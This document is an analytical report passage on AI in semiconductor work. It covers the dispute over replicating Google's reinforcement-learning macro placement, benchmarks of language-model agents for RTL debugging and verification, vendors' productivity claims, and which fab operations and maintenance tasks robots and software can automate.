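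Goldie and colleagues examined the training records for four of the six original test cases. In two, training had gone wrong partway through, and in the other two the program was still improving when the San Diego group stopped it. The San Diego group has since doubled the training length and repeated failed runs before giving up on a circuit. It found that training is unreliable even under fixed conditions. Two runs on Ariane at 12 nm used the same machine, software, circuit and random seed, but only one converged, for unknown reasons.

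**Unrepresentative circuits.** Older processes have different routing problems from modern ones, and Goldie and colleagues argue that the proxy cost needs different weights for older processes. The replication group therefore added two sets of 7 nm tests. One uses the Ariane file that Google had released for a TSMC process, and enlarged versions of it. The other moves the group's earlier designs to ASAP7, an academic 7 nm process.

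These changes only partly address the objection. Neither set contains a block from a recent commercial chip, and the 532-macro circuit is one processor repeated four times. For that circuit, the group reports that annealing achieved a lower proxy cost and shorter estimated wires in a fraction of the time, but it doesn't report better power or timing after routing.

In 2023, Cheng and colleagues replaced the commercial tool's starting locations by stacking every component on a single point. Google's code then produced wires 8 to 12 percent longer. The group concluded that the method had quietly relied on commercial software, and Markov repeated the claim. Goldie and colleagues replied that stacking the components had spoiled the grouping of standard cells, and that the network does not take the starting locations as input. On one block of a sixth-generation TPU, they skipped the step that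 uses the locations and found almost no change.

The update supports them. On Ariane at 7 nm, the group tried three stacked starts and one with no locations at all, and all four produced wires 3 to 7 percent shorter than the commercial tool's locations did. The omission from the *Nature* paper still makes the method harder to reproduce, but the locations do not seem to explain its results.

### The 7 nm results

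The following table lists several of the updated study's side experiments on Ariane in the academic 7 nm process. Each entry gives the range over all runs.

| Method | Proxy cost | Routed wires (mm) | Power (mW) | Total delay (ns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's code from scratch, 5 starting placements | 0.925–0.986 | 952–1,026 | 502–505 | 79–184 |
| Simulated annealing, 10 seeds | 0.912–0.943 | 887–905 | 501–505 | 37–141 |
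| Cadence's placer, 3 versions | 1.233–1.417 | 844–885 | 504 | 129–197 |

The longest wirelength from simulated annealing is shorter than the shortest from Google's code. The timing ranges overlap widely. Cadence's placer has the shortest wirelength, but ranking by proxy cost would put it last.

Goldie and colleagues also thought it unfair to compare their method with secret commercial software that came out years later and might have borrowed from it. But two of the three Cadence versions in the table predate the *Nature* paper, and both produced shorter wires than Google's code did.

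Power differs by less than 1 percent across all 18 layouts, so a chip designer would gain very little on this circuit from choosing one placer over another. The differences were larger on BlackParrot, which means the gain depends on the design.

The update's full comparison covers more circuits and includes fine-tuning from Google's weights. Cheng and colleagues conclude that annealing and human engineers still beat the latest AlphaChip by statistically significant margins, both in proxy cost and after routing, while using substantially fewer resources. Other researchers, including Sung-Kyu Lim and Stephan Held, have repeated the annealing results. As of November 2025, Cheng's group knew of no published reproduction by outsiders of the *Nature* paper's claims.

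Google's method might work better with DREAMPlace, a newer program that Google's team now recommends for placing the clusters of standard cells. At a reviewer's request, the San Diego group tested AlphaChip with DREAMPlace, but the reviewers later advised leaving the results out of the journal paper, and the group put them online instead.

The San Diego study had reproducibility problems of its own. Goldie and colleagues say they asked more than ten times, starting in February 2024, for the processed 45 nm circuits behind its main table and never received them. They could not have repeated the 12 nm tests either, because that process is confidential. Cheng and colleagues say all the code, scripts and data for the updated paper are now public.

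The largest remaining gap in the evidence concerns Google's own circuits. In Google's blind test on 20 TPU blocks, engineers ranked anonymous layouts by their final measurements, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip came first most often, followed by the human engineers and then the commercial placers. The order was nearly reversed on San Diego's larger public designs. TPU blocks may suit the method unusually well, or Google's internal version may be better than the released one. Independent tests on a few retired TPU blocks would help decide between these explanations.

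The public tests weaken the claim that reinforcement learning sharply improved what chip designers can achieve. A program that places macros overnight may still save engineers weeks. But if simulated annealing or an existing commercial tool does the same, estimates of AI's effect on chip design, and so on the hardware feedback loop, should not treat that saving as unique to AI.

### What *Nature* did and what the court papers contain

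*Nature* published the original paper in June 2021 with a commentary by Kahng, who urged others to replicate the work. He later retracted the commentary. In *For the Record*, Kahng (2023) says he was also one of the paper's reviewers from November 2020. He co-created RePlAce, a rival method, and has tested the paper's method himself.

On 20 September 2023 *Nature* warned readers in a note on the paper that its performance claims had been challenged and that the editors were investigating. A second round of peer review followed. In September 2024 the journal removed the note and published an addendum by the original authors. It has not retracted the paper.

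Goldie and colleagues say the investigation found entirely in their favour, and quote a private letter of April 2024 in which a senior editor wrote that "there is little that actually needs correcting". Markov says the addendum mostly repeats the authors' earlier arguments and adds results from just one more confidential TPU block. The journal's decision means its editors saw no need for a retraction or a formal correction.

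The court papers come from a lawsuit in Santa Clara County, California. Satrajit Chatterjee, a researcher Google dismissed in 2022, sued the company for wrongful termination under the state's whistleblower laws. He alleges in his complaint that there was fraud in the research behind the *Nature* paper. According to Markov, he also alleges that Google had obtained better results with commercial tools before it submitted the paper.

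Goldie and colleagues cite two sworn declarations from June 2022 in the same case. In one, a Google investigator says Chatterjee told her that he suspected fraud but had no evidence of it. The other gives the committee's reasons for rejecting *Stronger Baselines*. All of these documents contain statements by people on one side or the other. By late 2024, neither Markov nor the *Nature* authors had cited a court ruling on whether the allegations were true.

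### Benchmarks for finished layouts

A few common rules for testing could have prevented much of this dispute. Researchers would use public circuits, including some from modern processes, and release the processed files as well as the original designs. They would give every method the same amount of computation, and either count pre-training toward it or state how many designs share the pre-training. They would finish all the layouts with the same commercial or open-source tool and compare power, timing and area after routing. They would also run each method several times per circuit to show how much of the difference between methods is due to chance.

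ChiPBench, a benchmark that a group in China published in 2024, follows part of this approach. According to Markov, it compares seven placement methods on 20 circuits, seven of which have macros, using measurements of the finished layout. The machine-learning methods did worse than RePlAce, DREAMPlace and AutoDMP. The benchmark provides little evidence about Google's method itself, because its creators could not reproduce that method.

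A fair comparison is difficult even with public circuits and finished layouts, partly because the choice of clock speed affects the result. In the San Diego researchers' 2023 tests, the 12 nm BlackParrot circuit had such a relaxed clock target that no method produced late signals, so the test could not distinguish the methods on timing. The target for the 12 nm MemPool Group circuit was so strict that every method missed it by a wide margin. The researchers suggested adjusting both targets.

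A competition may attract new methods that academic comparisons miss. In the *macro place challenge 2026*, the chip-design software company Partcl and the trading firm Hudson River Trading offer $20,000 for better macro placement algorithms that balance congestion, timing, power delivery and area. Their example is ibm01, one of the 17 IBM circuits, with 246 macros and 7,269 nets. Its largest macro is 33 times the size of its smallest, so it tests how well a method places macros of different sizes, which Ariane cannot do because its memories are identical. On this circuit the San Diego group measured a proxy cost of 1.66 for Google's code, 1.32 for annealing and 1.00 for RePlAce. An entrant who beats those scores will have found a better optimiser of the proxy cost, but showing that it produces a better chip will still require a circuit that a routing tool can finish.

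## Tests of language-model agents in chip design

Language models can work on much more of chip design than macro placement, because RTL, tests and tool scripts are all text. An agent is a language model that can also edit files, run tools such as simulators and use the results to choose its next step. Agents write RTL quickly, but that shortens a project only if verification keeps up.

### Why verification takes so long

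A block with only 100 one-bit storage elements has 2^100 possible states, far too many to simulate. Engineers instead write a testbench, a program that feeds inputs to the simulated block and compares its outputs with those of a reference model, which separately describes correct behaviour. They have to work out which input sequences might expose a mistake. When the outputs differ, the error may be in the design, the reference model or the test.

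*DVBench* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a buffer that wrongly drops a value if it repeats the one before. Two consecutive random 32-bit words match about once in 4.3 billion pairs, so a test with a million random words has roughly one chance in 4,300 of finding the bug, even if it runs every line of the buffer's code. An engineer who thinks to send the same word twice in a row finds it immediately.

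Functional verification takes an average of 49 percent of the time on a chip project, according to a 2026 survey on Verification Academy, the training site of the design-software company Siemens EDA. Clarke's *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design*, which covers the 2024 edition of the survey, reports that some demanding projects employ five verification engineers for every designer. Chips can fail even when every block is correct, because firmware, power behaviour and real workloads interact in ways that no team had tested, according to Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study*.

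A bug that goes unnoticed until the chip comes back from the fab can force a second tape-out, or respin. Engineers have to find the fault in the real chip, correct the design, verify it again and wait for new wafers. OpenAI had a revised version of its Jalapeño chip in the fab about three months after the first chips came online, which gives a rough idea of the delay before manufacturing. Manufacturing then takes another two to six months, going by Wong and colleagues' shortest estimate and Jalapeño's first time through the fab. A respin on that schedule would take five to nine months and require new masks. An urgent repair might go faster, especially if it changes only the upper wiring layers and the fab has kept back wafers finished up to those layers.

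### How often the first chips work

Siemens EDA and Wilson Research Group run the survey usually cited for how often projects achieve first-silicon success, meaning they avoid a respin. Flaherty, in *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success*, quotes a Siemens executive who puts the share at 32 percent in 2020, 24 percent in 2022 and 14 percent in 2024, when 75 percent of projects were behind schedule. In the 2026 edition, only 5 percent of respondents on chip projects reported first-silicon success (Siemens EDA, *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*).

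These four figures do not form a single trend. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* explains that the company recruited people from industry lists until 2022 and through a sample provider from 2024, which brought in more respondents responsible for whole systems. They may count a firmware or power problem that an RTL specialist would not, so part of the drop between 2022 and 2024 could come from asking different people.

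The drop from 14 to 5 percent would be easier to interpret if it were clear that both surveys recruited in the same way. According to a later account they did, but Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report*, published with the 2024 results, describes a random sample from purchased industry lists, which is hard to reconcile with that account. Some questions in 2024 also had many blank answers.

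The 2026 sample had 604 participants, of whom 320 worked on chips and the rest on FPGAs, which users can rewire after manufacture. Five percent of the chip group is 16 people, with a sampling error of about 2.4 percentage points either way. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the fall if the 2024 group was of similar size, but a change in the kinds of project might. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* reports particularly strong participation from teams that design processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to verify. Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* reports that the decline in 2024 was sharpest among companies that used to buy chips and now design their own, including the large cloud companies.

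Siemens, which sells AI agents for verification, wrote the survey questions and analysed the answers. The executive whom Flaherty quotes cited the falling success rate while presenting such tools. However, Siemens took some precautions in 2024, when it left its own customer list out of the sample and had Wilson run the survey. Harry Foster, who leads the study, says the 2026 data do not establish why success fell. The survey also did not compare similar projects with and without better verification software, so it cannot show how many respins the software would have prevented.

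### What the benchmarks ask of an agent

Older benchmarks mostly tested whether a model could write a short piece of RTL. On the most widely used one, VerilogEval, the best systems score above 95 percent, but *ChipCraftBrain* (2026) puts the average answer at only 16 lines of code.

Newer benchmarks cover more of an engineer's work. Nvidia's *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems*, or CVDP (Pinckney, Deng and colleagues, 2025), contains design, debugging and verification problems written by about 35 hardware engineers. *HWE-Bench* (Cui, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses bugs from the history of six open-source projects. In *TicTacBench* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), agents have to rewrite circuits that are too slow for their clock. One of the ten tasks in the pilot of *CLOSER-Bench* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) was to write tests that catch hidden faults. In *DVBench* (Qian and colleagues),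 agents have to produce a complete test environment.

| Benchmark | Size | What counts as success | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVDP, code generation | 783 problems, including comprehension | The answer passes hidden checks, mostly in simulation | 34% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| HWE-Bench | 417 bugs | A test that failed before the repair now passes | 70.7% | GPT-5.4 |
| TicTacBench | 30 circuits | No signal arrives late after layout, and the function is unchanged | 53.3% | GPT-5.4 |
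| CLOSER-Bench, test-writing task | 17 hidden faults in one block | Tests catch the faults and accept the correct design | 17 of 17, in one run | GPT-5.6 |
| DVBench | 95 designs | The test environment passes every check, including bug detection | 21.05% | GPT-6 Astra |

The scores come from different models on different tasks, so they do not show a trend over time. The CVDP results cover models from early 2025 and are most useful for comparing tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 48 percent of the problems that asked for RTL from a written specification and 53 percent of those that asked for a bug fix. It solved 25 percent of those that asked for test inputs and only 6 percent of those that asked for a checker, the part of a testbench that decides whether an output is correct.

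Later CVDP scores can hide this weakness. *ChipCraftBrain* uses 302 of the 783 problems and leaves out all the testbench and assertion problems, partly because they need a commercial simulator. CVDP also includes 166 problems meant for agents with tools, but Pinckney and colleagues gave them to models as single questions. *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (2026) reports no known earlier study that ran CVDP with agents as intended.

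### Repairing bugs and meeting the clock

In HWE-Bench, the agent receives a bug report and the whole project, and has up to six hours to produce a fix. GPT-5.4 repaired 34 of 35 bugs in CVA6, a fairly small processor, but only 64 percent of those in OpenTitan, a security chip with 1.5 million lines of code. Size was not the main difficulty, since GPT-5.4 repaired only 63 percent of the bugs in Rocket Chip, which has about a thirtieth as much code as OpenTitan. Over 40 percent of the Rocket Chip cases concern configuration or the connections between blocks, where the symptom often appears far from the cause.

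One of the processors, for example, misreported illegal instructions. The fault was in the stage that fetches instructions, but agents kept editing the controller, where the simulation log showed the error. On other tasks an agent corrected the RTL but did not update a register description that had to change with it. Forty-five of the 417 tasks were not solved by any of the seven models.

The best agent cost an average of $1.81 per task, so even a 70 percent success rate could save engineers a lot of work. The tasks are easier than ordinary debugging because someone has already found each bug and described it clearly. The repairs are also public, so a model may have seen some of them in training. However, GPT-5.4 is no longer a leading model, and newer ones may well score higher.

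TicTacBench tests agents on a later stage of design, when engineers try to get every signal to arrive on time. The agent can rearrange the logic and use a quick timing estimate a limited number of times. It sees an analysis of the original layout but cannot lay out its own version. The researchers do that afterwards with open-source tools.

GPT-5.4 succeeded on 16 of the 30 circuits. Its changes made the product of area and delay 7 percent worse on average, so the extra speed often required a larger circuit. The quick timing estimate also misled agents, because many designs that met the clock target before layout missed it afterwards. Wang and colleagues improved the success rate by 9 percent by giving agents written guidance on standard procedure, which suggests that some failures came from not following it. The circuits are small and mostly arithmetic or control logic, and the benchmark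 excludes designs centred on memories, so the result may not apply to a large AI chip.

### Finding bugs nobody has reported

Zhou and colleagues compared bug repair and bug finding on the same block, a converter between data buses of different widths. Three agents each fixed the two known faults, then had to extend a testbench to catch 17 faults they could not see. The agent using GPT-5.6 caught all 17 in under 11 minutes. The agent using Big-Pickle caught only one, and the agent using DeepSeek-V4 wrote a test that rejected the correct design. Each agent had a single attempt, so the ranking is uncertain, but the gap is large enough to suggest that skill at repair is a poor guide to skill at verification.

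The full version of CLOSER-Bench will start agents on the same design at different stages and limit how often they can run resource-intensive tools. This is meant to show whether an agent that gets a poor layout goes back and changes the RTL or wastes its limited tool runs adjusting the layout. Zhou and colleagues had not yet run that comparison as of their July 2026 paper.

DVBench covers something closer to a verification engineer's whole assignment. The agent gets a specification and a list of the block's inputs and outputs, but not the RTL. It has to list the features that need testing, plan the tests, write a reference model and build the testbench. It can run simulations of the hidden design to debug its work, but it receives no scores until the end. The finished testbench must accept the correct design, exercise enough of it and detect deliberately broken versions. Experts prepared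 ten broken versions for each task. The reference model must also match the design's outputs exactly.

GPT-6 Astra, working in OpenAI's agent software Codex, succeeded on 20 of the 95 designs, and Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 16. Qian and colleagues found that testbenches with high coverage often missed the planted bugs, and that many failures began with an incomplete list of features. If the agent doesn't list "repeated values" as something the buffer must handle, later steps are unlikely to test it.

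The all-or-nothing scoring may understate how useful agents are to an engineer, who could repair a nearly correct testbench and can usually consult the RTL. The tasks are also substantial. Nineteen experts spent three months preparing the benchmark, or about two and a half weeks of expert time per task if they worked full time, though that includes writing the specifications and planting the bugs. Agents could therefore save a lot of labour despite the low score. But the score counts against letting them verify a chip unsupervised, since the failures include tests that run properly but miss bugs.

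Using a Claude model, the agents in *AgentDV* (2026) write and run a set of tests for a design in about 150 seconds, for $0.11. At that price, a company could afford thousands of attempts, so cost is unlikely to limit their use, but somebody still has to judge which tests check the right behaviour.

### The vendors' figures

The companies that sell design software report much larger gains. Cadence advertises up to ten times the productivity with its ChipStack agents, and Synopsys advertises reaching validated RTL up to 50 times faster. Neither figure comes from an independent measurement.

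| | Cadence | Synopsys |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Up to 10 times the productivity | Up to 50 times faster |
| Task | Selected tasks in writing and verifying RTL | One selected workflow that ends in validated RTL |
| Baseline | No common baseline with Synopsys | No common baseline with Cadence |
| Who measured it | Cadence | Synopsys |

In *Between Spark and Silicon*, Zihao Wang warns against comparing or multiplying the figures in these claims, because the companies chose different tasks, baselines and standards of acceptance. An "up to" figure describes the best case, and the average over all tasks could be far lower.

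If "validated" means that the RTL passes an existing set of tests, an agent could plausibly reach that point in a fraction of an engineer's time, but even the best agent usually fails if the word means that a new testbench would catch the kinds of bugs in DVBench. A vendor could settle the matter by giving the same specification to engineers with and without the agent, then counting the hours each group needs and the bugs that an independent team later finds. Wang cites a randomised trial of this kind in software, in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. Those tools date from early 2025, so the result may no longer hold, but it shows that a tool can write code quickly and still slow its users down.

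Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8 percent of participants in the 2026 survey used AI in verification beyond pilot projects, but only 9.0 percent had integrated it broadly across the work. The survey counts older machine learning and optimisation as AI, so the 82.8 percent figure is weak evidence about the use of agents. Participants said the main benefits were productivity and faster debugging, and the main barriers were poor fit with existing tools, lack of good data and lack of trust. First-silicon success fell over the same two years, and the survey cannot show whether it would have fallen further without AI.

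### AI developers' own chips

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, an agent that repeatedly rewrites code and keeps the best versions, had made a small improvement to an arithmetic circuit for an upcoming TPU by removing unnecessary bits. Google's engineers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly. DeepMind's paper adds that the standard software used later in the design process had independently found the same saving. The agent's contribution was to find it earlier, in the RTL (the code that describes the circuit), where engineers could review it.

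Goldie and Mirhoseini, who led Google's work on graph placement, have since founded Ricursive Intelligence to automate chip design more broadly. Its plan is close to the hardware feedback loop. The company's founding shows that experienced researchers and investors take the idea seriously, but that is weaker evidence that the idea works than a measured result on a chip would be.

Design Conductor, built by a team at the start-up Verkor, has gone furthest towards designing a processor without people. Zhou and colleagues say it turned a short specification into a complete layout that met its timing targets. Such a layout shows that an agent can carry a design through every software stage, but it would still contain any bug that the agent's own tests missed. Manufacturing and testing the processor would be a much stronger check. Wang notes that agent benchmarks have not established that agents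 can successfully deliver silicon.

Jalapeño has passed that check, but it was not designed largely by agents. To separate the models' contribution from the engineers', OpenAI would have to publish which blocks its models wrote or changed, how many of the models' proposals the engineers rejected, and how many bugs in the first chips came from the models and how many from the engineers.

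## What operating fabs automate and what people still do

In a modern fab, people hardly touch the wafers. Robots carry them, and software chooses the next machine, loads the recipe and corrects small errors. People look after the machines and deal with events the software doesn't recognise. Their speed affects how long machines stand idle, and therefore how long wafers wait.

### What runs without people

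Modern fabs use wafers 300 mm across. *반도체소자 제조공장으로부터의 참고* (2017), a Korean article on fab logistics, describes how fabs move them. A sealed carrier holds 25 wafers, and a vehicle on a ceiling track sets it down on the load port, a shelf at the front of the machine. Carriers and load ports follow common standards, so the same vehicles can serve machines from different makers.

Companies design this transport into new fabs, as an engineer at the chipmaker GlobalFoundries explains in Semiconductor Engineering's *Increasing Roles For Robotics In Fabs*. Many older fabs have no ceiling tracks, and people there still push carriers on carts.

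A central program, the manufacturing execution system, tracks every lot and records what happens at each machine. *Automation And Control*, a set of teaching notes from learn-semis, lists among its functions dispatching (picking each machine's next lot) and recipe management (sending the machine the right recipe). The reinforcement-learning programs of Yeganeh and colleagues are meant to improve dispatching, but they have run only in a simulator. Machines and factory software can exchange recipes and records because they share standards that go back to the early 1980s, according to Golra's *Why the global semiconductor industry needs SEMI EDA standards* (2025).

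While a machine runs, fault-detection software compares its pressure, gas flow, power and temperature with their normal patterns. If a reading goes out of range, the software can stop the machine or put the lot on hold. SK hynix, a South Korean maker of memory chips, uses AI in this way, according to The Dong-Ilbo's *AI 데이터로 중무장하는 SK* (2026).

The same sensor readings can partly replace measurements. In virtual metrology, a model learns from past runs how the readings relate to the measured result, then predicts the result for unmeasured wafers. It might learn, for example, that a 1 percent drop in plasma power makes a trench 0.8 nanometres shallower.

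SK hynix also uses AI to decide which measurements its development teams can skip. The company told the newspaper that its measuring tools now handle 30 times as much and that yield has improved. It has an interest in reporting a large gain, and skipping measurements raises throughput even if some of the skipped ones would have revealed a problem.

### A run-to-run correction

Run-to-run control closes the process-control loop by adjusting the recipe between runs. *Stability analysis of semiconductor manufacturing process with EWMA run-to-run controllers* (2015) describes the most widely used kind of controller. It assumes that the result Y of run t depends on a recipe setting u in a straight line:

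Y_t = βu_t + a_t

Here β is how strongly the machine responds to the setting, and a_t is an offset that changes as the machine ages. The controller has an assumed response, b, and an estimate of the offset, â. After each measurement it updates the estimate:

â_t = λ(Y_t − bu_t) + (1 − λ)â_(t−1)

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the latest result counts. The controller then chooses the setting that should hit the target T:

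u_(t+1) = (T − â_t) / b

Suppose a trench should be 100 nanometres deep and the machine etches 2 nanometres per second. With an estimated offset of zero, the controller sets the etch to 50 seconds. Then residue on the chamber walls reduces the depth by 4 nanometres. With λ = 0.5, the next runs go as follows.

| Run | Etch time (s) | Depth (nm) | New estimate of the offset (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|
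| 1 | 50.00 | 96.0 | −2.00 |
| 2 | 51.00 | 98.0 | −3.00 |
| 3 | 51.50 | 99.0 | −3.50 |
| 4 | 51.75 | 99.5 | −3.75 |

The error halves with every run. With λ = 1 the controller would remove it in one step, but it would also treat every measurement error as a real change. If the measuring tool read 4 nanometres too low, the next trench would come out 4 nanometres too deep.

Measurements often arrive late. If each result came one run later, a second run would leave the machine at 96 nanometres before the correction began. Delay also reduces how much error in b the controller can tolerate. With λ = 0.5 and immediate results, the errors die out as long as the machine responds less than four times as strongly as the controller assumes. With a one-run delay, it must respond less than three times as strongly.

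Cleaning the chamber also causes an error. It removes the residue and returns the true offset to zero, but the controller still uses its old estimate of −3.75. It therefore sets the next etch to almost 51.9 seconds, and the trench comes out 3.75 nanometres too deep. A virtual metrology model trained on data from a chamber with worn parts has a similar problem once those parts are replaced. After maintenance, someone has to reset the models or check them against test wafers.

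### Work that still needs people

Much of the work people still do is preventive maintenance, which consists of scheduled inspection, cleaning, part replacement and calibration. Chip companies still rely heavily on operators' experience and manual work for it, and record many of the tasks by hand, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductor Industry*.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Using Predictive Maintenance To Boost IC Manufacturing Efficiency* gives an example from PDF Solutions, which supplies software to fabs. A robot that moves wafers inside a vacuum chamber can make 11 million movements before it fails. At 86,000 movements a day, it reaches that limit in about 127 days, so the fab services it every 90 days. PDF Solutions estimates that each service stop costs around $21 million, because a machine that handles 300 wafers an hour loses a day's work, or 7,200 wafers worth $3,000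 each.

That overstates the loss, because a stop delays wafers rather than destroying them. Even the busiest machine in the fab processes each wafer many times, so losing it for a day reduces output by far fewer than 7,200 finished wafers. A fab would still have an obvious reason to pay for a sensor that let it service the robot three times a year instead of four.

After maintenance or a breakdown, workers requalify the machine, which means showing that it makes good wafers again. They look for damage, run test wafers and measure them. McKinsey's *Revolutionizing semiconductor fab operations with AI* claims that automated checks can cut downtime by an average of 30 percent, or about 15 hours per failure. That implies a typical failure stops a machine for about 50 hours.

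Such a saving could shorten queues. Suppose a machine has 634 hours of work to do in a 30-day month and fails once. With 50 hours of downtime, it is busy for 95 percent of the remaining time, compared with 93 percent if the downtime is 35 hours. By Kingman's formula, this reduces the average wait for the machine by almost 30 percent, even if arrivals and processing times are as irregular as before.

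McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on such projects, also says that AI monitoring removes the need for test wafers. This claim is hardest to believe right after maintenance, which may have changed how the sensor readings relate to the wafers.

People are still needed to diagnose excursions, which are sudden departures from the normal range, when the cause is new. Suppose particles appear on wafers from three machines that the fab's records don't connect, and an engineer remembers that last week a contractor reconnected a gas line the machines share. A program couldn't find that link in the fab's data because the data don't contain it. When the data do contain the cause, they also contain many coincidental correlations. For this reason, the summary of a workshop held by SEMI, the chip-equipment industry's trade association, calls purely statistical AI unreliable for finding root causes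 and recommends models that represent cause and effect.

Someone also has to decide whether to stop a machine or release a lot that software has put on hold. If a false stop would cost $20,000 and a bad lot $75,000, stopping costs less on average whenever the chance of a real fault is above about 21 percent. Engineers can estimate that chance from past cases when the fault is familiar, but they have to guess quickly when it is new, because more wafers are on their way.

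Experienced workers do this partly by habit. SK group, the parent of SK hynix, is trying to capture that habit in a project that records veterans' decisions and the sensor data they had at the time. An employee of the group's software company told The Dong-A Ilbo that veterans sometimes stop production and sometimes only watch in what looks like the same situation. The project covers energy, chemicals, shipbuilding and batteries, and is still being validated.

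Permanent changes to a process take even longer to approve. McKinsey says a review board typically spends nine to twelve months on experiments, data analysis and trial lots, and that AI could shorten this by up to 20 percent. At best, the review would still take about seven to ten months, much of it probably spent waiting for lots to come through the fab.

### Replacing a worn ring

Maintenance is the work that companies most want to give to robots. One common job on an etching machine is to replace the ring that surrounds the wafer, which the plasma slowly wears away. It goes roughly like this:

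1. Software predicts that the ring will soon be too thin, picks a quiet period and creates a work order. The dispatching system sends lots to other machines.
2. A storeroom worker finds the new ring, and a technician brings it to the machine, unpacks it without contaminating it and checks the label.
3. The technician shuts off the gases and power, purges the chamber and confirms that it is safe to open.
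4. The technician opens the chamber and lifts out the old ring, which may be stuck.
5. Someone removes the polymer that has built up on the chamber walls.
6. The technician installs the new ring, presses it into position and tightens the bolts that seal the chamber.
7. The machine pumps the air out and tests for leaks. If it leaks, the technician has to find out where.
8. Engineers run test wafers, reset the control models and return the machine to production.

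The first step needs no robot, and machines for the fifth and sixth already exist. Lam Research launched Dextro, a robotic arm on a mobile base, in 2024. It clears polymer from the chamber walls without anyone taking the chamber apart, and tightens the sealing bolts to specification, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lam Research unveils Dextro, a maintenance robot for fabs*. People get the bolts wrong 5 percent of the time. If that is the rate for each bolt and a job involves ten, about 40 percent of jobs contain at least one mistake.

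Lam also says that Dextro installs consumable parts twice as accurately as people do, which affects how evenly the machine etches near the wafer's edge (reported in Plant Services' *Maintenance Mindset*). An executive in charge of etching at Samsung told The Robot Report that the robot helps improve yield and is a milestone toward an autonomous fab.

A robot is most likely to fail at the second, fourth and seventh steps. In the second, the ring may arrive in a bag that only hands can open, with a label whose position varies by supplier. In the fourth, a stuck ring needs some force, but too much breaks it. In the seventh, a leak can come from a scratched seal, a loose bolt or a speck of dirt, and the robot can't assume it tightened the bolts correctly. Dextro avoids most of these problems because a technician operates it and does the rest of the job.

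### Is the obstacle technology or standards?

Shim's *SEMI Releases White Paper on PM Automation* summarises a study of this problem that SEMI released in 2026, which found that more than 97 percent of component logistics are not designed for robots. Shim doesn't specify whether that figure counts shipments, types of part or handling steps, but it is consistent with the trouble with the bagged ring. The study also found an average gap of more than eight years between recognising the need for standards and deploying automation in fabs.

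The eight-year figure for automated maintenance is a forecast. According to the Asia Business Daily, the industry groups behind the white paper surveyed 79 people from companies including Intel, Samsung and SK hynix in July and August 2025. About half expected automated maintenance to take ten years, and the average answer was 8.23 years, so the other half must have averaged about six and a half.

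The white paper proposes standards in eight areas:

- equipment designed for robots
- universal robot interfaces
- shared data dictionaries and communication protocols
- logistics and packaging
- modular equipment
- cleanliness and safety
- links between scheduled maintenance and failure prediction
- testing with digital twins (detailed simulations of the real equipment)

SEMI concludes that the remaining challenge is interoperability, not technology. It develops industry standards, so it has a reason to see the problem this way. According to SEMI's *Smart Manufacturing Initiative*, the Korean working group that wrote the paper belongs to a SEMI body set up to promote automation.

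Wafer transport is good evidence for SEMI's view. Once carriers and load ports had standard shapes, fabs could buy vehicles and machines from different companies and expect them to fit together. Maintenance has no comparable standards. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung forms team dedicated to developing robots for chip plants* (2026) reports that Samsung has to standardise maintenance work before it can deploy robots, because part locations and procedures differ between machines.

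Maintenance is harder to automate than moving wafer carriers, which are all the same shape and which vehicles always set down the same way. A maintenance robot has to handle parts of many shapes inside cramped chambers, and some of those parts are worn or stuck. Standard connectors and data formats won't make this work easy.

Dextro is a partial test of SEMI's claim, because Lam makes both the robot and the machines it services. At launch, Dextro worked only with Lam's Flex G and H etching machines, so Lam didn't have to agree on an interface with anyone else. Even so, the robot does only a few steps, under a technician's control. If interoperability were the only obstacle, a robot from the machine's own maker would probably do more of the job. But Lam may have chosen the most profitable steps first, and its machines were not designed with robots in mind.

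That last difficulty seems to matter most to people in the industry. SEMICON Korea's *Advancing Autonomous Fabs* reports that 87.3 percent of respondents in the survey named equipment not designed for automation as a major obstacle. A standard could require equipment makers to leave room for a robot's arm, but they would still have to redesign the chamber, show that it etches as well as the old one and persuade fabs to buy it. Fabs also keep expensive machines for many years, so the old designs will stay in use for a long time.

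SEMI's schedule suggests that even the standards will be slow to arrive. In late 2025 SEMI set up a task force on communication with maintenance robots. In July 2026 its South Korean safety committee approved a project to write a safety guideline for mobile robots in fabs. The project form (SEMI, 2026) rates the work "Extremely Difficult", the category for projects where expertise is scarce or agreement is very hard to reach, and gives October 2029 as the planned approval date.

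The claim is therefore about half right. Missing standards explain why each fab has to solve the same problems again and why pilot projects don't spread, but not why robots still need a technician beside them on machines from a single maker.

### What companies report from their fabs

Several chipmakers have published results from using AI in working fabs. The figures below come from the companies or from press reports about them.

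| Company | Reported result | What it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | Processing time down by more than 50% | Maintenance and defect analysis | Executive's statement |
| Samsung | Recovery time down to about a third | Production after an equipment fault | Executive's statement |
| Intel | Anomalies found 30% faster | Ultrapure water supply | Company paper |
| Intel | About $7.5 million saved a year | Contaminated water prevented | Company estimate |
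| SK hynix | None yet | AI agents in packaging and testing | Press report |
| Samsung, SK hynix and Micron | None yet | Shared charging for fab robots | Press reports |

Do Seung-yong (also spelled Doh), who leads SK hynix's digital transformation, gave the 50 percent figure at an Nvidia conference in March 2026. According to ZDNet Korea (2026), the saving comes from software that turns engineers' judgement and know-how into data. Do gave no baseline or number of cases, and it is unclear whether the time includes physical work. If a ten-hour repair includes four hours of diagnosis, halving the diagnosis time shortens the repair by only a fifth. Do also said SK hynix expects robots and smarter transport to cut spare-parts stock by 30 percent.

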